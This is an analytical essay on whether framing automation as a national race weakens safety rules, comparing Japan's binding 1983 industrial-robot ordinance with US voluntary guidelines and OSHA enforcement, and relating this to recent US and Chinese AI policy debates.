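# How the contest to automate shaped safety rules for robots, and what it suggests about AI

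## The claim that a national race weakens safety rules, and how to test it

Since about 1980, governments have described the spread of industrial robots, and later of artificial intelligence, as a contest that nations win or lose. Japan and the United States were the main rivals in robotics, while American officials talk mostly about China as their rival in AI. Over the same period, governments have had to decide how much to require employers and developers to guard against harm from these machines. Does a government become less willing to require safety when it says the country must win at automation?

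Several scholars of AI policy think that a national race weakens safety rules. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned that a race could encourage corner-cutting on safety and governance, and that the story of a race carries risks too. Such a story can affect policy even when the supposed rival is not racing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that striving to be first to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks) risks a race to the bottom, in which countries lower protections one after another to avoid losing business or position. They also think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. The legal scholar Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice"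 for the underlying belief that every month of extra speed helps national security more than removing any risk through oversight would.

These arguments are illustrated with examples, mostly from a few years of AI policy. The record on robots is longer and includes injuries that can be counted. But the claim needs to be stated precisely before anyone can test it.

### Four terms

Competitiveness framing means describing a technology chiefly as a contest between nations, so that people judge a policy by whether it helps the country lead. Senator Ted Cruz gave a clear example in 2025. Announcing a Senate hearing called "Winning the AI Race", he said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to saddle developers with European-style regulations. A minister who only mentions exports in a speech about robots is not using this framing.

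A safety constraint requires a developer or employer to do something, or not to do something, to prevent harm. For example, the American lockout/tagout rule requires employers to have a machine's power shut off and locked off before workers service it, so that nobody can start it by mistake.

Crowding out happens when a government drops, weakens, delays or never proposes a safety constraint because of the contest, and would otherwise have adopted it. A likely example is President Trump's decision on 21 May 2026 to call off the signing of an executive order on AI hours before the ceremony. He was worried that the order could weaken America's edge, according to Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026). Crowding out is hard to establish because nobody can directly observe what a government would have done without the contest.

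A country's appetite for safety constraints, meaning its readiness to adopt and enforce them, shows in the rules its government makes, the money and staff it gives to enforcement, and public support. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces, has listed two citations from 2020 to 2022 that referred to industry standards for robots, both of which followed a death. That suggests a modest appetite, though a full measure would also need the number of inspections and of robots.

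### How a race could push rules aside

A national race weakens safety rules most visibly when opponents attack a rule as helping the rival country. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made AI companies test powerful models for safety before release. A website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. After such an attack, the rule's supporters must show not only that testing prevents harm at a reasonable cost but also that it gives China no advantage, which is much harder. Abiri describes this as an ordinary policy choice turning into a question of national survival, with leniency as the only patriotic answer.

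The contest can also take up legislators' limited hearing time and budget, leaving less of both for safety rules. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while its contractors were warning about Chinese spending. That increase alone is little evidence of an effect on safety, since money for military AI need not come out of inspection budgets. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that the race framing "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement". She is well placed to judge, but this is a judgement, not a measurement. The effect is hard to test because it mainly results in rules never being drafted, which leaves no votes to count.

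Finally, a government can leave the safety rules alone and change the body responsible for them, by cutting its budget, renaming it with a more commercial purpose, or letting voluntary standards take over its job. In its 2025 submission on federal AI policy, OpenAI proposed a "tightly-scoped framework for voluntary partnership" with the federal government and complained that a patchwork of other rules could undermine American leadership. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that in autumn 2026 Trump announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six technology companies while rejecting such calls. A voluntary accord is stronger than no agreement but weaker than a law, so whether it counts as crowding out depends on whether a law was on its way.

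Race talk does not always weaken safety rules. Anthropic's 2025 submission used the rivalry with China to argue that federal agencies should be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly. Senate Democrats have argued that good guardrails would help America lead. Whether race talk weakens or strengthens safety rules therefore needs to be tested case by case.

### Other explanations for the same outcome

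A government may weaken safety rules simply because it dislikes regulation. Trump told reporters about the postponed AI order at an Oval Office event, and a photo caption in Associated Press' *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (2026) identifies the event's subject as the loosening of a federal refrigerant rule. A general dislike of regulation, rather than a race with China, may explain why the administration relaxed refrigerant and AI rules on the same day.

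The effect of lobbying is harder to separate out. Companies oppose costly rules with whatever argument is available, and they have used China as an argument for years. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, he warned that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) attributes the May postponement to lobbying by technology figures. They would probably have lobbied even if China had not existed, but the framing may make the same lobbying more effective. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America described an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". A test should therefore measure how often the lobbying succeeds, rather than whether it took place.

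Transformer's article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, who also co-wrote the 2018 warning, so these are not independent sources for the claim.

Regulators also sometimes hold back because of technical uncertainty, either because they do not know what to require or because what they first asked for was impossible. For example, according to Abiri, the final version of China's 2023 rules on generative AI differed from the draft in two substantive ways. It dropped blanket licensing before launch, and it dropped a clause on truth and accuracy that he calls unrealistic. The licensing change could well be a concession to the race, but the race is hardly needed to explain the accuracy change, since no developer could guarantee that a language model's output would be true.

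The last alternative explanation is a shortage of accidents. Safety agencies often act after somebody dies, and a new technology causes few deaths while few machines are in use. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a US federal research body, published its alert on robots in December 1984, five months after a robot killed a factory worker. A regulator that did little may have been waiting for evidence, without considering foreign competition.

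### Evidence that would separate them

Comparing countries in the same race is the most useful check. If the race makes governments less willing to impose safety rules, rivals should loosen theirs together. If one tightens while the other holds back, domestic causes must explain much of the difference. With robots, Japan adopted compulsory rules in 1983, while the United States adopted voluntary guidelines. With AI, China gave up blanket licensing but kept compulsory algorithm filings and security assessments, and in 2025 Trump rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI, calling its requirements "onerous". The AI comparison is slightly unfair because the Chinese rules also enforce "core socialist values", which is censorship rather than safety. A leader and a laggard could also respond differently to the same race, a possibility explored in formal models of AI races.

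Dates can also test the claim, because race talk cannot have weakened a rule that was already weak. Transformer dates American fear of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. But the United States already lacked a workplace standard specific to robots by 2008, according to an archived copy of OSHA's *Robotics* page last reviewed that year, and OSHA's current technical manual for inspectors lists only general standards. The rivalry with China therefore did not create the gap, though it could be helping to keep it open, and the earlier rivalry with Japan may have played a part.

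Timing also shows how large an effect was. By 2 June 2026, less than two weeks after Trump postponed the first order, a new one asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models (the most capable at a given time) before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). If the race blocked the first order, it did so only briefly, although the new order may be weaker.

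The reasons that decision-makers give are the most direct evidence and the easiest to fake. When the White House postponed signing an AI executive order, Trump said he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) cites anonymous sources who said several chief executives could not attend, but Fortune reported that executives were already travelling to Washington for the ceremony. The postponement therefore has three competing explanations, which are the race with China, scheduling and lobbying. ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that in September he was still playing down the need for checks on AI, again so as not to cede the edge to China. This consistency is some reason to take him at his word. A reason deserves more weight if an official wrote it down before the decision or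 gave it in private. Researchers studying China lack even public hearings, and Abiri concedes that they must infer motives from official messages and successive drafts.

A case of crowding out would be convincing if officials drafted a rule in response to known accidents, had a workable technical fix, and abandoned the rule after the race talk started, while they kept tightening safety rules in industries with no foreign rival. Few real cases will meet all of these conditions, so most verdicts will be a matter of degree.

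### How a factory robot injures people

For robots, at least, the danger that safety rules should prevent is well understood. An industrial robot is a programmable arm with a tool on the end, such as a gripper or a welding torch. It can move fast and with great force through a space much larger than its base, but it usually works in only part of that space, so a bystander may assume the rest is safe. When the program reaches a rarely used movement, the arm can strike the bystander or crush them against something solid.

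A robot that is standing still may only be waiting for a signal. OSHA describes a service worker who cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the system was in automatic mode. The sensor then signalled that the way was clear, and the robot resumed its program and hit the worker. In another case, a colleague accidentally tripped the power switch while a maintenance worker was servicing a robot, and the robot's arm struck the worker's hand.

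Both accidents happened during maintenance, which is typical. Studies in Sweden and Japan indicated that many robot accidents occur outside normal operation, during programming, testing, repair and adjustment, when a person may have to stand within the arm's reach while the power is on. To teach a robot, a programmer steers it with a hand-held control and records a series of positions. Steering mistakes are easy to make. If the arm is mounted overhead, for example, a command to go left can send it to the programmer's right. The usual precautions are to limit the arm to 250 millimetres per second during teaching and to give the programmer a three-position switch that permits movement only in its middle position, so the robot stops if the programmer lets go or clenches in panic.

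For everyone else the basic protection is a fence, which keeps people out of the arm's reach. The fence has a gate for access, fitted with an interlock, a switch that stops the robot when the gate opens. The death that prompted NIOSH's alert *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984) shows how this can fail. The victim was a 34-year-old die-cast operator with fifteen years' experience and a week's robotics training. A safety rail with an interlocked entry ran around two sides of the robot. He apparently went over, through or around the rail, presumably to clear scrap metal from the floor, and the back end of the robot pinned him against a steel pole. The interlock didn't stop the robot because he hadn't used the entry. NIOSH recommended backup sensors, such as light curtains or floor sensors, that stop the robot whenever a person crosses the barrier by any route.

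Fences take up floor space, and opening a gate stops the line. Employers therefore have a reason to want collaborative operation, in which a robot and a person work in the same space at the same time without a fence between them. The robot must slow or stop as people approach, or limit the force of any contact so that it does not injure them. Whether a given set-up is safe depends on a risk assessment, which documents the ways the machine can hurt someone and the measures chosen against each.

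### Binding rules and consensus standards

Much of the detail above, including the three-position switch, comes from a document that American inspectors cannot enforce directly. A binding rule, such as lockout/tagout, is a legal requirement that an inspector or court can enforce. A consensus standard is a technical standard agreed by industry and experts, and it is voluntary unless a law adopts it. The main American robot standard, R15.06, is a consensus standard. It reproduces an international standard and calls for a documented risk assessment before each robot installation goes into use. OSHA lists such standards under a warning that they "are NOT OSHA regulations".

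In practice, the line between voluntary and binding rules is less clear. A factory owner can make R15.06 binding on the firm that installs the robots by writing it into the contract. The law firm Orr & Reno points out in *OSHA Updates the Safety Guidance for Industrial Robots* that the robot chapter of OSHA's manual is "not a rule" but can support a citation under the binding rules on hazardous energy and machine guarding. It can also support one under the General Duty Clause, a catch-all duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards. OSHA used that clause in both of the robot citations that followed deaths. In one case, a robot had completed an automated cycle and pinned an employee against a guardrail.

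A consensus standard therefore protects workers whose employers choose to follow it, and may affect other workers only after an accident. When a government replaces a binding rule with a consensus standard, the safety constraint weakens even if the wording stays the same, because inspectors can no longer require compliance before an accident. Still, there are legitimate reasons to prefer consensus standards. American standards bodies must reaffirm or revise theirs roughly every five years, which helps them keep up with new machines. A country that relies on consensus standards may want few safety constraints, or it may reasonably worry that binding rules would become outdated as robots change.

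## Japan, 1978 to 1993: the leader in robots made safety fences compulsory

Japan does not fit easily with the claim that a race weakens safety rules. In the early 1980s most observers saw it as the leader in industrial robots, and in 1983 its Labour Ministry made safety measures for them compulsory. *Safety problems with Industrial Robots and FTA* (Kawaguchi, Sugimoto and colleagues, 1982), a technical note from the ministry's safety institute, put the number in use in Japan at more than 90,000. Comparisons between countries need care because there was no agreed definition of a robot. The Japanese industrial standard included simple arms that repeat a fixed sequence, while some Americans thought only more advanced machines should count.

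Japan's lead in robots was partly deliberate. According to a 1983 US government report on why America was importing so many Japanese robots, Japan had until shortly before then concentrated on quickly installing "as many industrial robots as Japanese industry could be induced to absorb". The historian Chris Miller quotes the report in an article posted by the speakers' agency WWSG. In 1983 the Japanese government also joined companies and universities in a project to develop robots for jobs too dangerous or unhealthy for people, according to *The Effects of Programmable Automation on the Work Environment*, a 1984 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

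These American accounts of a competitor show a national drive to install robots, but they don't show that Japanese ministers judged policies by whether they helped Japan lead. Japan was therefore clearly in a race, but it is a less certain example of competitiveness framing.

### The death at Akashi

On 4 July 1981 Kenji Urada, a 37-year-old maintenance worker, went to deal with a faulty robot at Kawasaki Heavy Industries' plant in Akashi, in western Japan. Opening the safety barrier would have cut the robot's power, but he climbed over it. The robot started moving and pinned him against another machine. Some newspapers wrote that it had stabbed him, but according to Fujimori's *On the Special Regulation of Industrial Robots*, a Japanese-language paper on the law that followed, he died because the robot's arm pressed on his back and ruptured his internal organs.

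Officials announced the death only in December, after the local labour authorities had investigated it. The foreign press then called Urada the first person killed by a robot, although a robot had killed Robert Williams at a Ford plant in Michigan in January 1979.

Urada's accident followed a common pattern, in which a robot suddenly resumes its program while someone is clearing a fault. Kawaguchi and colleagues describe another worker who saw a defective part on a conveyor, noticed that the robot beside it had stopped, and climbed up to remove the part. They think he tripped a limit switch, which set the arm moving. It pinned him from behind. Workers often had to go near the robots because the machines kept breaking down. In a 1981 survey by the magazine *Nikkei Mechanical*, 28.7% of the answers put the average time between failures at under 100 hours, or about four days of continuous running.

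The Labour Ministry surveyed robot use nationwide in July 1982, with a sample of 190. Fujimori reports that the survey found six robot accidents in 1981, including Urada's, and that five involved contact with the arm. OTA cites a ministry survey covering a longer period, which counted 2 workers killed, 9 injured and 37 narrow escapes since 1978.

These numbers are small beside 90,000 robots, but they are probably too low. Official accident reports had no category for robots yet, so some robot accidents would have been counted under powered machinery. Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986), in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*, found four Japanese deaths described in a 1983 publication. Three closely resemble accidents that Kawaguchi and colleagues described in 1982, which suggests that the ministry's count of two deaths missed some.

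Kawaguchi and colleagues also tried to compare the danger of robots with that of other machines. They used a Swedish survey that had found 15 accidents among about 270 robots over 30 months, or one accident a year for every 45 robots. Mechanical presses, the most accident-prone machines in Japan, had one a year for every 50. They warned that conditions in the two countries differed. Fifteen accidents is also a small number from which to calculate a rate. Japan's safety researchers nevertheless took the figures as a warning, although the Swedish survey had concluded that accidents were few.

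### What the 1983 rules required

The Labour Ministry responded by adding a section on robots to its *Ordinance on Industrial Safety and Health* (1972), which sets binding rules for employers. Since the law already let the ministry set such rules by ordinance, it did not need a new act of parliament. It issued the amendment on 20 June 1983, and most of it took effect on 1 July, less than two years after Urada's death. (OTA's 1984 study still describes the rules as being in draft.)

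The ordinance defines an industrial robot as a machine with a memory device and a manipulator, a part that works like a human arm. The machine must be able to extend, bend, raise, lower, swing or turn the manipulator automatically, using the stored information. This definition is broad enough to include the simple fixed-sequence arms that some Americans would not have called robots.

The ministry then exempted machines that it considered harmless. The best-known exemption is for robots whose drive motors have a rated output of 80 watts or less, roughly the power of a bright incandescent bulb. Only the largest motor counts, according to a digest of robot law by the Japan Robot Association (2018), so an arm with six 80-watt motors is exempt. The ministry also exempted robots still in research and development, and machines that only repeat one simple movement, since workers can predict what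 those machines will do.

For all other robots, employers have different duties depending on what the worker is doing. While a robot runs normally, Article 150-4 requires the employer to put up a fence or enclosure, or take other suitable measures, if contact could endanger workers. The ministry's guidance from 1983 lists what else is acceptable:

- light beams, ultrasonic sensors or pressure mats that detect a person
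- a rope or chain with a "no entry" sign, provided that the employer makes sure workers know about it
- a guard who keeps people out
- a television monitor, combined with a way of stopping the robot when someone approaches

The common claim that Japan made fences compulsory is therefore a simplification. Employers had to keep people away from a moving robot, and a fence was the standard way to do it. This flexibility was useful in 2013, when the ministry permitted collaborative operation by reinterpreting Article 150-4 without amending it.

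Article 150-3 requires the employer to write rules for teaching a robot, covering the speed of the arm, the signals between workers, and what to do in an emergency and when restarting. The programmer or a supervisor must be able to stop the robot immediately, and nobody else may operate the controls during the work. Before teaching starts, someone must check the wiring, the arm's movement, the brakes and the emergency stop.

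Article 150-5 requires the employer to stop the robot for inspection, repair, cleaning and adjustment, and to prevent anyone from restarting it, for instance by locking the start switch or posting a notice. If the work can only be done with the robot running, the employer must take precautions like those for teaching. Workers who teach or inspect robots must also have special classroom and practical training.

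Article 150-5 is more relevant to Urada's death than the fencing rule, because the robot at Akashi already had a barrier and he went over it. Japanese employers also already had a general duty to stop machines before cleaning or repairing them, though Fujimori notes that employers often violate this duty. He argues that robots still needed specific rules because their movements are hard to predict and electrical noise can set them off. Even so, much of the value of the new rules depended on employers enforcing a precaution they had often neglected with other machines.

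Japanese law requires a manufacturing licence for some especially dangerous machines, such as certain boilers and cranes, but it put no comparable duty on robot makers. A guideline published in September 1983 gave advice on choosing, installing and inspecting robots. The ministry may have been sparing an export industry, but there was also a technical reason to concentrate on the employer. Kawaguchi and colleagues had pointed out that customers use the same robot in such different ways that its maker cannot guarantee safety alone.

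The legal scholars Nakayama, Matsuo and Saito thought the ministry had done too little. In *Labor Law*, a review of the year's legislation, they wrote that the measures came "belatedly". They wanted employers to halt normal operation during teaching and inspection, except for trial runs, and wanted the rules to cover robots under development. Robots had spread through Japanese industry during the 1970s without any specific rule, so the criticism of the timing seems fair. The drive to install robots may have caused the delay, but the ministry waiting for accidents before it acted would explain it at least as well.

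### From a Japanese rule to an international standard

The 1983 rules later influenced other countries. Experts based a Japanese industrial standard on them, and the drafters of ISO 10218, the first international safety standard for industrial robots, referred to that standard. *Global harmonization of safety regulations for the use of industrial robots* (Saito, Hoshi and colleagues, 2015) dates the first edition of ISO 10218 to 1993. Three of the paper's four authors worked at the successor to the institute that helped write the 1983 rules, so they were describing their own institution's influence.

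The Japanese standard took from the ordinance the principle of isolation, in which guards and interlocks keep people away from the robot while it runs. ISO 10218 kept this approach until 2006, when a major revision based the standard on risk assessment and defined collaborative operation for the first time.

This is the reverse of a race to the bottom, since the leading country's protections became a model for others. It may also have suited Japanese manufacturers, who would have an advantage if foreign customers adopted the safety practices that customers in Japan already had to follow. Saito and colleagues do not mention this as a motive. The protection also became weaker as it spread, because Japan's ordinance was legally binding and ISO 10218 was only a consensus standard.

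### Why a leading country regulated

Accidents are the best-supported explanation for the rules. Fujimori writes that no robot rule existed until the Urada case showed the need for one, and Saito and colleagues say the ministry acted after a number of accidents during the rapid spread of robots. OTA says the survey led to the drafting of the rules. The order of events also fits, since the death came in 1981, the survey in 1982 and the rules in 1983.

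But a visible death is not enough to produce a rule. Urada's death was known abroad. The Los Angeles Times' *Robots May Imperil Safety, Group Warns* reports that in 1985 the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for work, was still citing a 1981 Japanese accident that was evidently his. The United States had a robot death two years before Japan did and still adopted no binding robot standard. The number of accidents may have mattered more than the publicity. Japan installed so many robots so quickly that it had several serious accidents within a few years, so the race to automate may itself have produced the evidence for regulating.

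A second possible reason is that the Labour Ministry was separate from the trade ministry, which was responsible for industrial growth. The Labour Ministry had its own researchers, its own survey and the power to issue the rules, so it could act without first persuading the trade ministry. However, neither Fujimori nor Saito and colleagues report any dispute between the two ministries, so it is unclear whether the separation was ever tested. OSHA was also part of a labour department, and the United States still relied on voluntary guidelines. The separation may have made the rules easier to adopt, but it can't explain the difference between the two countries.

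The need for workers to accept robots has more support, though most of it is indirect. Japanese companies usually moved workers to other jobs when they automated, and OTA reports that unions and quality circles (small groups of employees who solve production problems together) often helped plan how plants would use robots. The companies with the most active circles were also the leading users of robots. At Nissan, the union won a written agreement that the company would consult it before introducing labour-saving machines and would not dismiss anyone because of them. An employer who depends on such cooperation has good reason to avoid robots that injure people.

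The ministry's researchers also saw safety as a condition for the spread of robots. Kawaguchi and colleagues wrote that the dangers of robots should not be allowed to ruin their usefulness, and they warned that a technology whose harms go unsolved can put society under stress or even cause panic. That gives a country racing to automate a reason to regulate, and it contradicts the idea that safety and speed compete. But none of this shows that workers demanded the 1983 rules. Nissan's agreement was mainly about jobs, pay and training, and according to OTA, Japanese managers kept firm control despite all the consultation.

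The last possibility is that Japan could accept the burden of safety rules because it was ahead. A country with a comfortable lead loses little by slowing down slightly, while one that is behind may feel that it cannot slow down. The contrast with the United States fits this idea, but comparing two countries cannot separate the effect of Japan's lead from the countries' other differences, and no Japanese official is on record giving the lead as a reason.

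The rules also cost fairly little, so Japan did not need much of a lead to afford them. According to Kawaguchi and colleagues, the large car factories already had fairly thorough precautions because they had started using robots early and had learned from many malfunctions. For them, the ordinance mostly made existing practice compulsory. Smaller firms had more to change, but they could use a rope, a sign and clear instructions where a fence was too expensive, and the weakest robots were exempt. Japan's example is good evidence that a country can race and still regulate cheaply, but weaker evidence about what it would have done if safety had seriously slowed the robots down.

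## The United States, 1979 to 1992: fear of Japan and voluntary robot guidelines

American politicians described robots as a contest more openly than Japanese ministers did. In March 1983 Senator Lloyd Bentsen of Texas opened a congressional hearing on robots and employment by speaking of head-to-head competition with Japan and saying that the country "can't turn back the clock". He used the competition to argue that Americans had to accept automation, which is not an argument against fencing the machines. The hearing dealt mostly with the jobs that robots would remove and the retraining that workers would need, and hardly touched on safety.

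USITC, the federal commission that investigates the effects of imports, also had no heading for safety when it compared American and foreign robot makers, although a factory owner might well care how easy a robot was to guard. It compared them on price, performance, availability, supplier relationships, servicing and marketing.

By the end of the decade the fear of Japan was well founded. In 1991 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration assessed the robot industry after industry sources warned that it was rapidly losing ground to foreign competitors. Its *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry* found that American makers shipped $225.5 million worth of robots in 1984 and less than $150.6 million in 1989, while imports more than doubled to $181.4 million and took at least 62.7% of the market. The industry lost money in four of the five years from 1985 to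 1989, and many observers thought it was already too late to save.

BXA blamed small production volumes, early robots that were too complicated, and the help that Japanese and European governments gave their own makers. It also blamed American factories for buying robots slowly, partly because unskilled labour was cheaper than a robot and partly because of what it called the unions' "anti-automation bias". It did not blame safety rules. That is weak evidence that safety rules were harmless, since there were none specifically for robots, but BXA also did not blame the general rules on guarding machines, which applied to every factory that used robots.

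The idea of treating robot imports as a security matter returned in September 2025, when the Commerce Department opened a new investigation. The National Foreign Trade Council's *Comments on Section 232 National Security Investigation of Imports of Robotics* (2025) addresses that investigation.

### What Congress learned about working conditions

Congress still asked how automation affected workers during the race to automate. The Joint Economic Committee, two Senate committees and a House subcommittee on labour standards requested the study that became OTA's *Computerized Manufacturing Automation* (1984). OTA called automation's effect on the work environment "one of the most significant, yet largely neglected issues", and thought the federal government could act to make that effect favourable.

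For the chapter on working conditions, researchers visited seven small metalworking shops for a day each and spent three to eight days each at a tractor manufacturer, an aircraft manufacturer and a car company. The sample was small and not random, so it can show how accidents might happen but not how often.

The most useful evidence on safety came from the car plant, which had spent $60 million retooling in 1980 to build a new small car. The areas that the researchers studied had 64 robots. These had clearly improved safety by taking over hand-welding jobs in which people stood among flying sparks. But repair work had become more dangerous. Repair workers used to pull a broken welding gun aside and put in a spare, but now they had to fix the equipment in place while the line waited. Production workers also complained about pools of hydraulic oil and a greater risk of cuts.

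A union official at the plant blamed haste. When part of the line broke down, workers had to refill the conveyors quickly, which he called "a real incentive for people to cut corners". He had an interest in blaming management, but OTA largely agreed with him. The company kept few spare parts between stations, so one failure soon held up everyone else, and because the equipment was expensive, managers wanted to run it as much as possible. The line sometimes ran faster to make up for lost time. Supervisors of the repair crews were also under strain, and in one area first-line supervisors turned over at a rate of 150% a year.

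This suggests how competition could cause injuries without any change in the rules. A company under pressure to produce runs its line harder, and people take chances near the machines. A rule requiring fences would help only partly, because repair workers have to go inside them.

Some American companies protected their workers well without a robot rule. General Motors' safety manual of January 1983, six months before Japan's rules took effect, suggested thirteen safeguards, including barriers, lockout, slow speed and emergency stops. It sorted them by situation: an intruder, a programmer teaching the robot, a maintenance worker, and a person working side by side with the machine. Ford and Chrysler also had their own standards. At a shoe-machinery plant in Massachusetts, OTA's staff saw a welding robot guarded by pressure-sensitive floor pads and a chain that, when opened, stopped the robot.

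OTA found no American statistics on people hurt by robots, but reported that the Robotic Industries Association, the industry's trade body, was planning to collect some. Japan's Labour Ministry had run its own survey in 1982. Without American figures, OSHA would have struggled to show that robots needed their own rule.

### Two deaths and a request

American officials had two deaths to consider. In January 1979 Robert Williams climbed a storage rack at a Ford plant in Michigan to fetch parts because the automatic system that normally fetched them was malfunctioning. According to OTA, the system's arm moved silently, so he did not know it had restarted when it hit him in the head. In 1983 a jury ordered the company that made the system to pay his family $10 million.

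The verdict matters because American workers generally cannot sue their employer over an injury and instead receive workers' compensation, a no-fault insurance scheme. They or their families can still sue the machine's maker. Robot makers therefore had a financial reason to agree on safety standards whatever OSHA did. The Williams case may have hurried them, but that is only a guess.

The second person killed, in July 1984, was the die-cast operator whom a robot crushed against a steel pole. NIOSH presented his death as part of a growing problem of "the failure of workers to recognize all the hazards" of robots. This was partly fair, since he had ignored his instructions and his colleagues' warnings. But he was standing behind the robot, outside the area where the arm worked, and probably thought he was safe there. Besides telling workers to be careful, NIOSH recommended clear space around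 every moving part and a second worker standing by to switch off the robot whenever someone had to go within its reach.

NIOSH could only recommend, because Congress had given OSHA the power to make rules. The NIOSH alert therefore ended by asking managers, trade journal editors, robot designers and safety inspectors to adopt its advice.

Federal officials seem to have overlooked the Williams case. Sanderson and colleagues, who worked at NIOSH, described the 1984 death as the first publicly documented robot fatality in the country, and OSHA made a similar claim in 1987. Newspapers had covered Williams's death, and OTA had described it to Congress in April 1984. The officials may not have counted a parts-retrieval system as an industrial robot, which would be defensible. Either way, leaving out his death made the problem look newer and smaller than it was.

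### An industry standard and OSHA's guidelines

By 1984 the Robotic Industries Association had organised a committee of robot producers to write safety guidelines. The committee produced the consensus standard R15.06, published in 1986, which covered how to build, install, guard, test and maintain robots and how to train the people working with them. Producers knew the machines best, but they also had an interest in requirements that would not deter customers.

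OSHA responded a year later with *Guidelines for Robotics Safety* (1987), an instruction to its own staff. The agency noted the "burgeoning use of robots in industry" and the fear that injury rates might rise without adequate guards and training. It told its inspectors that they "may use" R15.06 to evaluate robot safety. States that ran their own safety programmes did not have to act on the instruction.

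The advice was good. OSHA preferred a fence that a person could not climb over or crawl under, with an interlocked gate, and it wanted the restart switch outside the fence. It accepted a low rail or hanging chain only where the hazard was minimal and a proper fence was not feasible. It rejected warning lights and sirens as a substitute for guards. It also wanted written policies to name the people allowed to work with robots. The guidelines were stricter about barriers than Japan's binding rules, which let employers use a rope or chain with a sign, but American employers did not have to follow them.

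### How OSHA enforces safety without a robot rule

OSHA has never issued a rule specific to robots, according to its current robotics page. The same page lists binding rules for woodworking machinery, abrasive wheels, rubber mills and mechanical power presses, so the agency does not oppose rules for particular machines.

The main reason for the difference is probably timing. The law that created OSHA in 1970 gave the agency about two years to turn existing consensus standards into binding rules without the usual public procedure. OSHA adopted its rules for those older machines this way. The first robot standard appeared in 1986, long after that period ended, so a robot rule would have had to go through the usual, slower procedure. Control Design's *Educating OSHA compliance officers on robot safety* (2016) puts the time needed to create or change an OSHA standard at eight to ten years.

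OSHA relies on general rules instead. Its machine guarding rule, which covers robots because they are machines, requires employers to protect workers from a machine's hazards by one or more methods of guarding. Where no rule fits, OSHA can use the general duty clause.

To win a case under that clause, OSHA has to prove four things:

- a hazard existed in the workplace
- the employer or its industry recognised the hazard
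- the hazard was likely to cause death or serious physical harm
- a feasible way to remove or greatly reduce it was available

A consensus standard helps OSHA with the second and fourth points. If robot makers and users have agreed in writing that people need protection from a moving arm, an employer can hardly claim that nobody recognised the danger or knew what to do about it.

This gives R15.06 some legal weight without making it law. In a letter to a lawyer in Louisville, OSHA (2002) considered an employer that had built a robotic assembly line to the current edition of the standard, then learned that a new edition was coming. OSHA said the employer must judge whether the update was necessary to give workers equal or greater protection. If an inspector later found workers exposed to a serious hazard, OSHA could cite the employer under the general duty clause.

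In practice, OSHA is fairly unlikely to penalize an employer who follows R15.06. According to Control Design, Jim McManus, an OSHA safety specialist, told a robot safety conference in 2016 that such an employer would "have no issues with OSHA". He also admitted that an inspector had probably never seen a collaborative robot and would need the employer to explain the safeguards. An inspector who depends on the employer's explanation will catch a missing fence more easily than a badly designed system. McManus was speaking thirty years after the first R15.06, and inspectors in the 1980s are unlikely to have known more.

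### Deregulation with and without Japan

In February 1981, President Reagan ordered agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of every major new rule and, where the law allowed, to issue it only if the benefits were greater. The White House budget office reviewed the results. This made new rules harder to issue in every field, including those with no foreign rival. A 1980 Supreme Court decision on benzene, a chemical that causes cancer, already required OSHA to show a significant risk before regulating. With two known deaths and no accident statistics, OSHA would have had trouble justifying a robot rule under either test.

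Fear of Japan clearly did affect some safety rules in the same period, and the best example concerns cars. A federal rule would have required automatic seat belts or airbags in new cars from the 1982 model year. In 1981 the Reagan administration reopened the rule, citing the difficulties of the American car industry, which was losing sales to Japanese imports, and then delayed and cancelled it. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that the government had not justified the cancellation, and the government issued a new version in 1984. This comes close to crowding out, although the government also argued that the rule would save fewer lives than expected.

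Unlike a robot rule, the car rule already existed, was expensive, and applied directly to a product that competed with Japanese ones. Robot fences cost a factory much less, so fewer people would have had a reason to oppose them in the name of competing with Japan.

The Council on Competitiveness, which Vice President Dan Quayle led from 1989, sounds like the clearest case of a race weakening rules. President George H. W. Bush had it review regulations that burdened business, and it repeatedly intervened on industry's side. In 1990, after the council objected, the Environmental Protection Agency dropped a plan to make towns separate a quarter of their rubbish for recycling before burning the rest. The council also pushed for a clean air rule that let factories raise some emissions without public notice, and for a narrower definition of protected wetlands.

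None of these rules, including those on town incinerators and wetlands, had much to do with competition from Japan. The council used "competitiveness" mostly to mean lower costs for American business, which reflected a general dislike of regulation. Its record shows how loosely the word can be used, but it is poor evidence that a race with another country weakened the rules. The council also came too late to explain OSHA's choice of guidelines in 1987.

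The budget office's review did extend to worker safety. In 1992 the office held up an OSHA proposal to limit exposure to toxic substances in construction, farming and shipping work, arguing that the cost could reduce wages and so harm workers' health. This objection, too, was about cost and did not depend on a foreign rival.

### The lockout rule

OSHA adopted one binding rule in these years that protects people who work with robots better than a fence does, the lockout/tagout rule of September 1989. It requires employers to write a shut-off procedure for servicing each machine and train workers to use it. The worker normally puts a personal lock on the switch and checks that the machine has no power. A warning tag can replace the lock in some circumstances.

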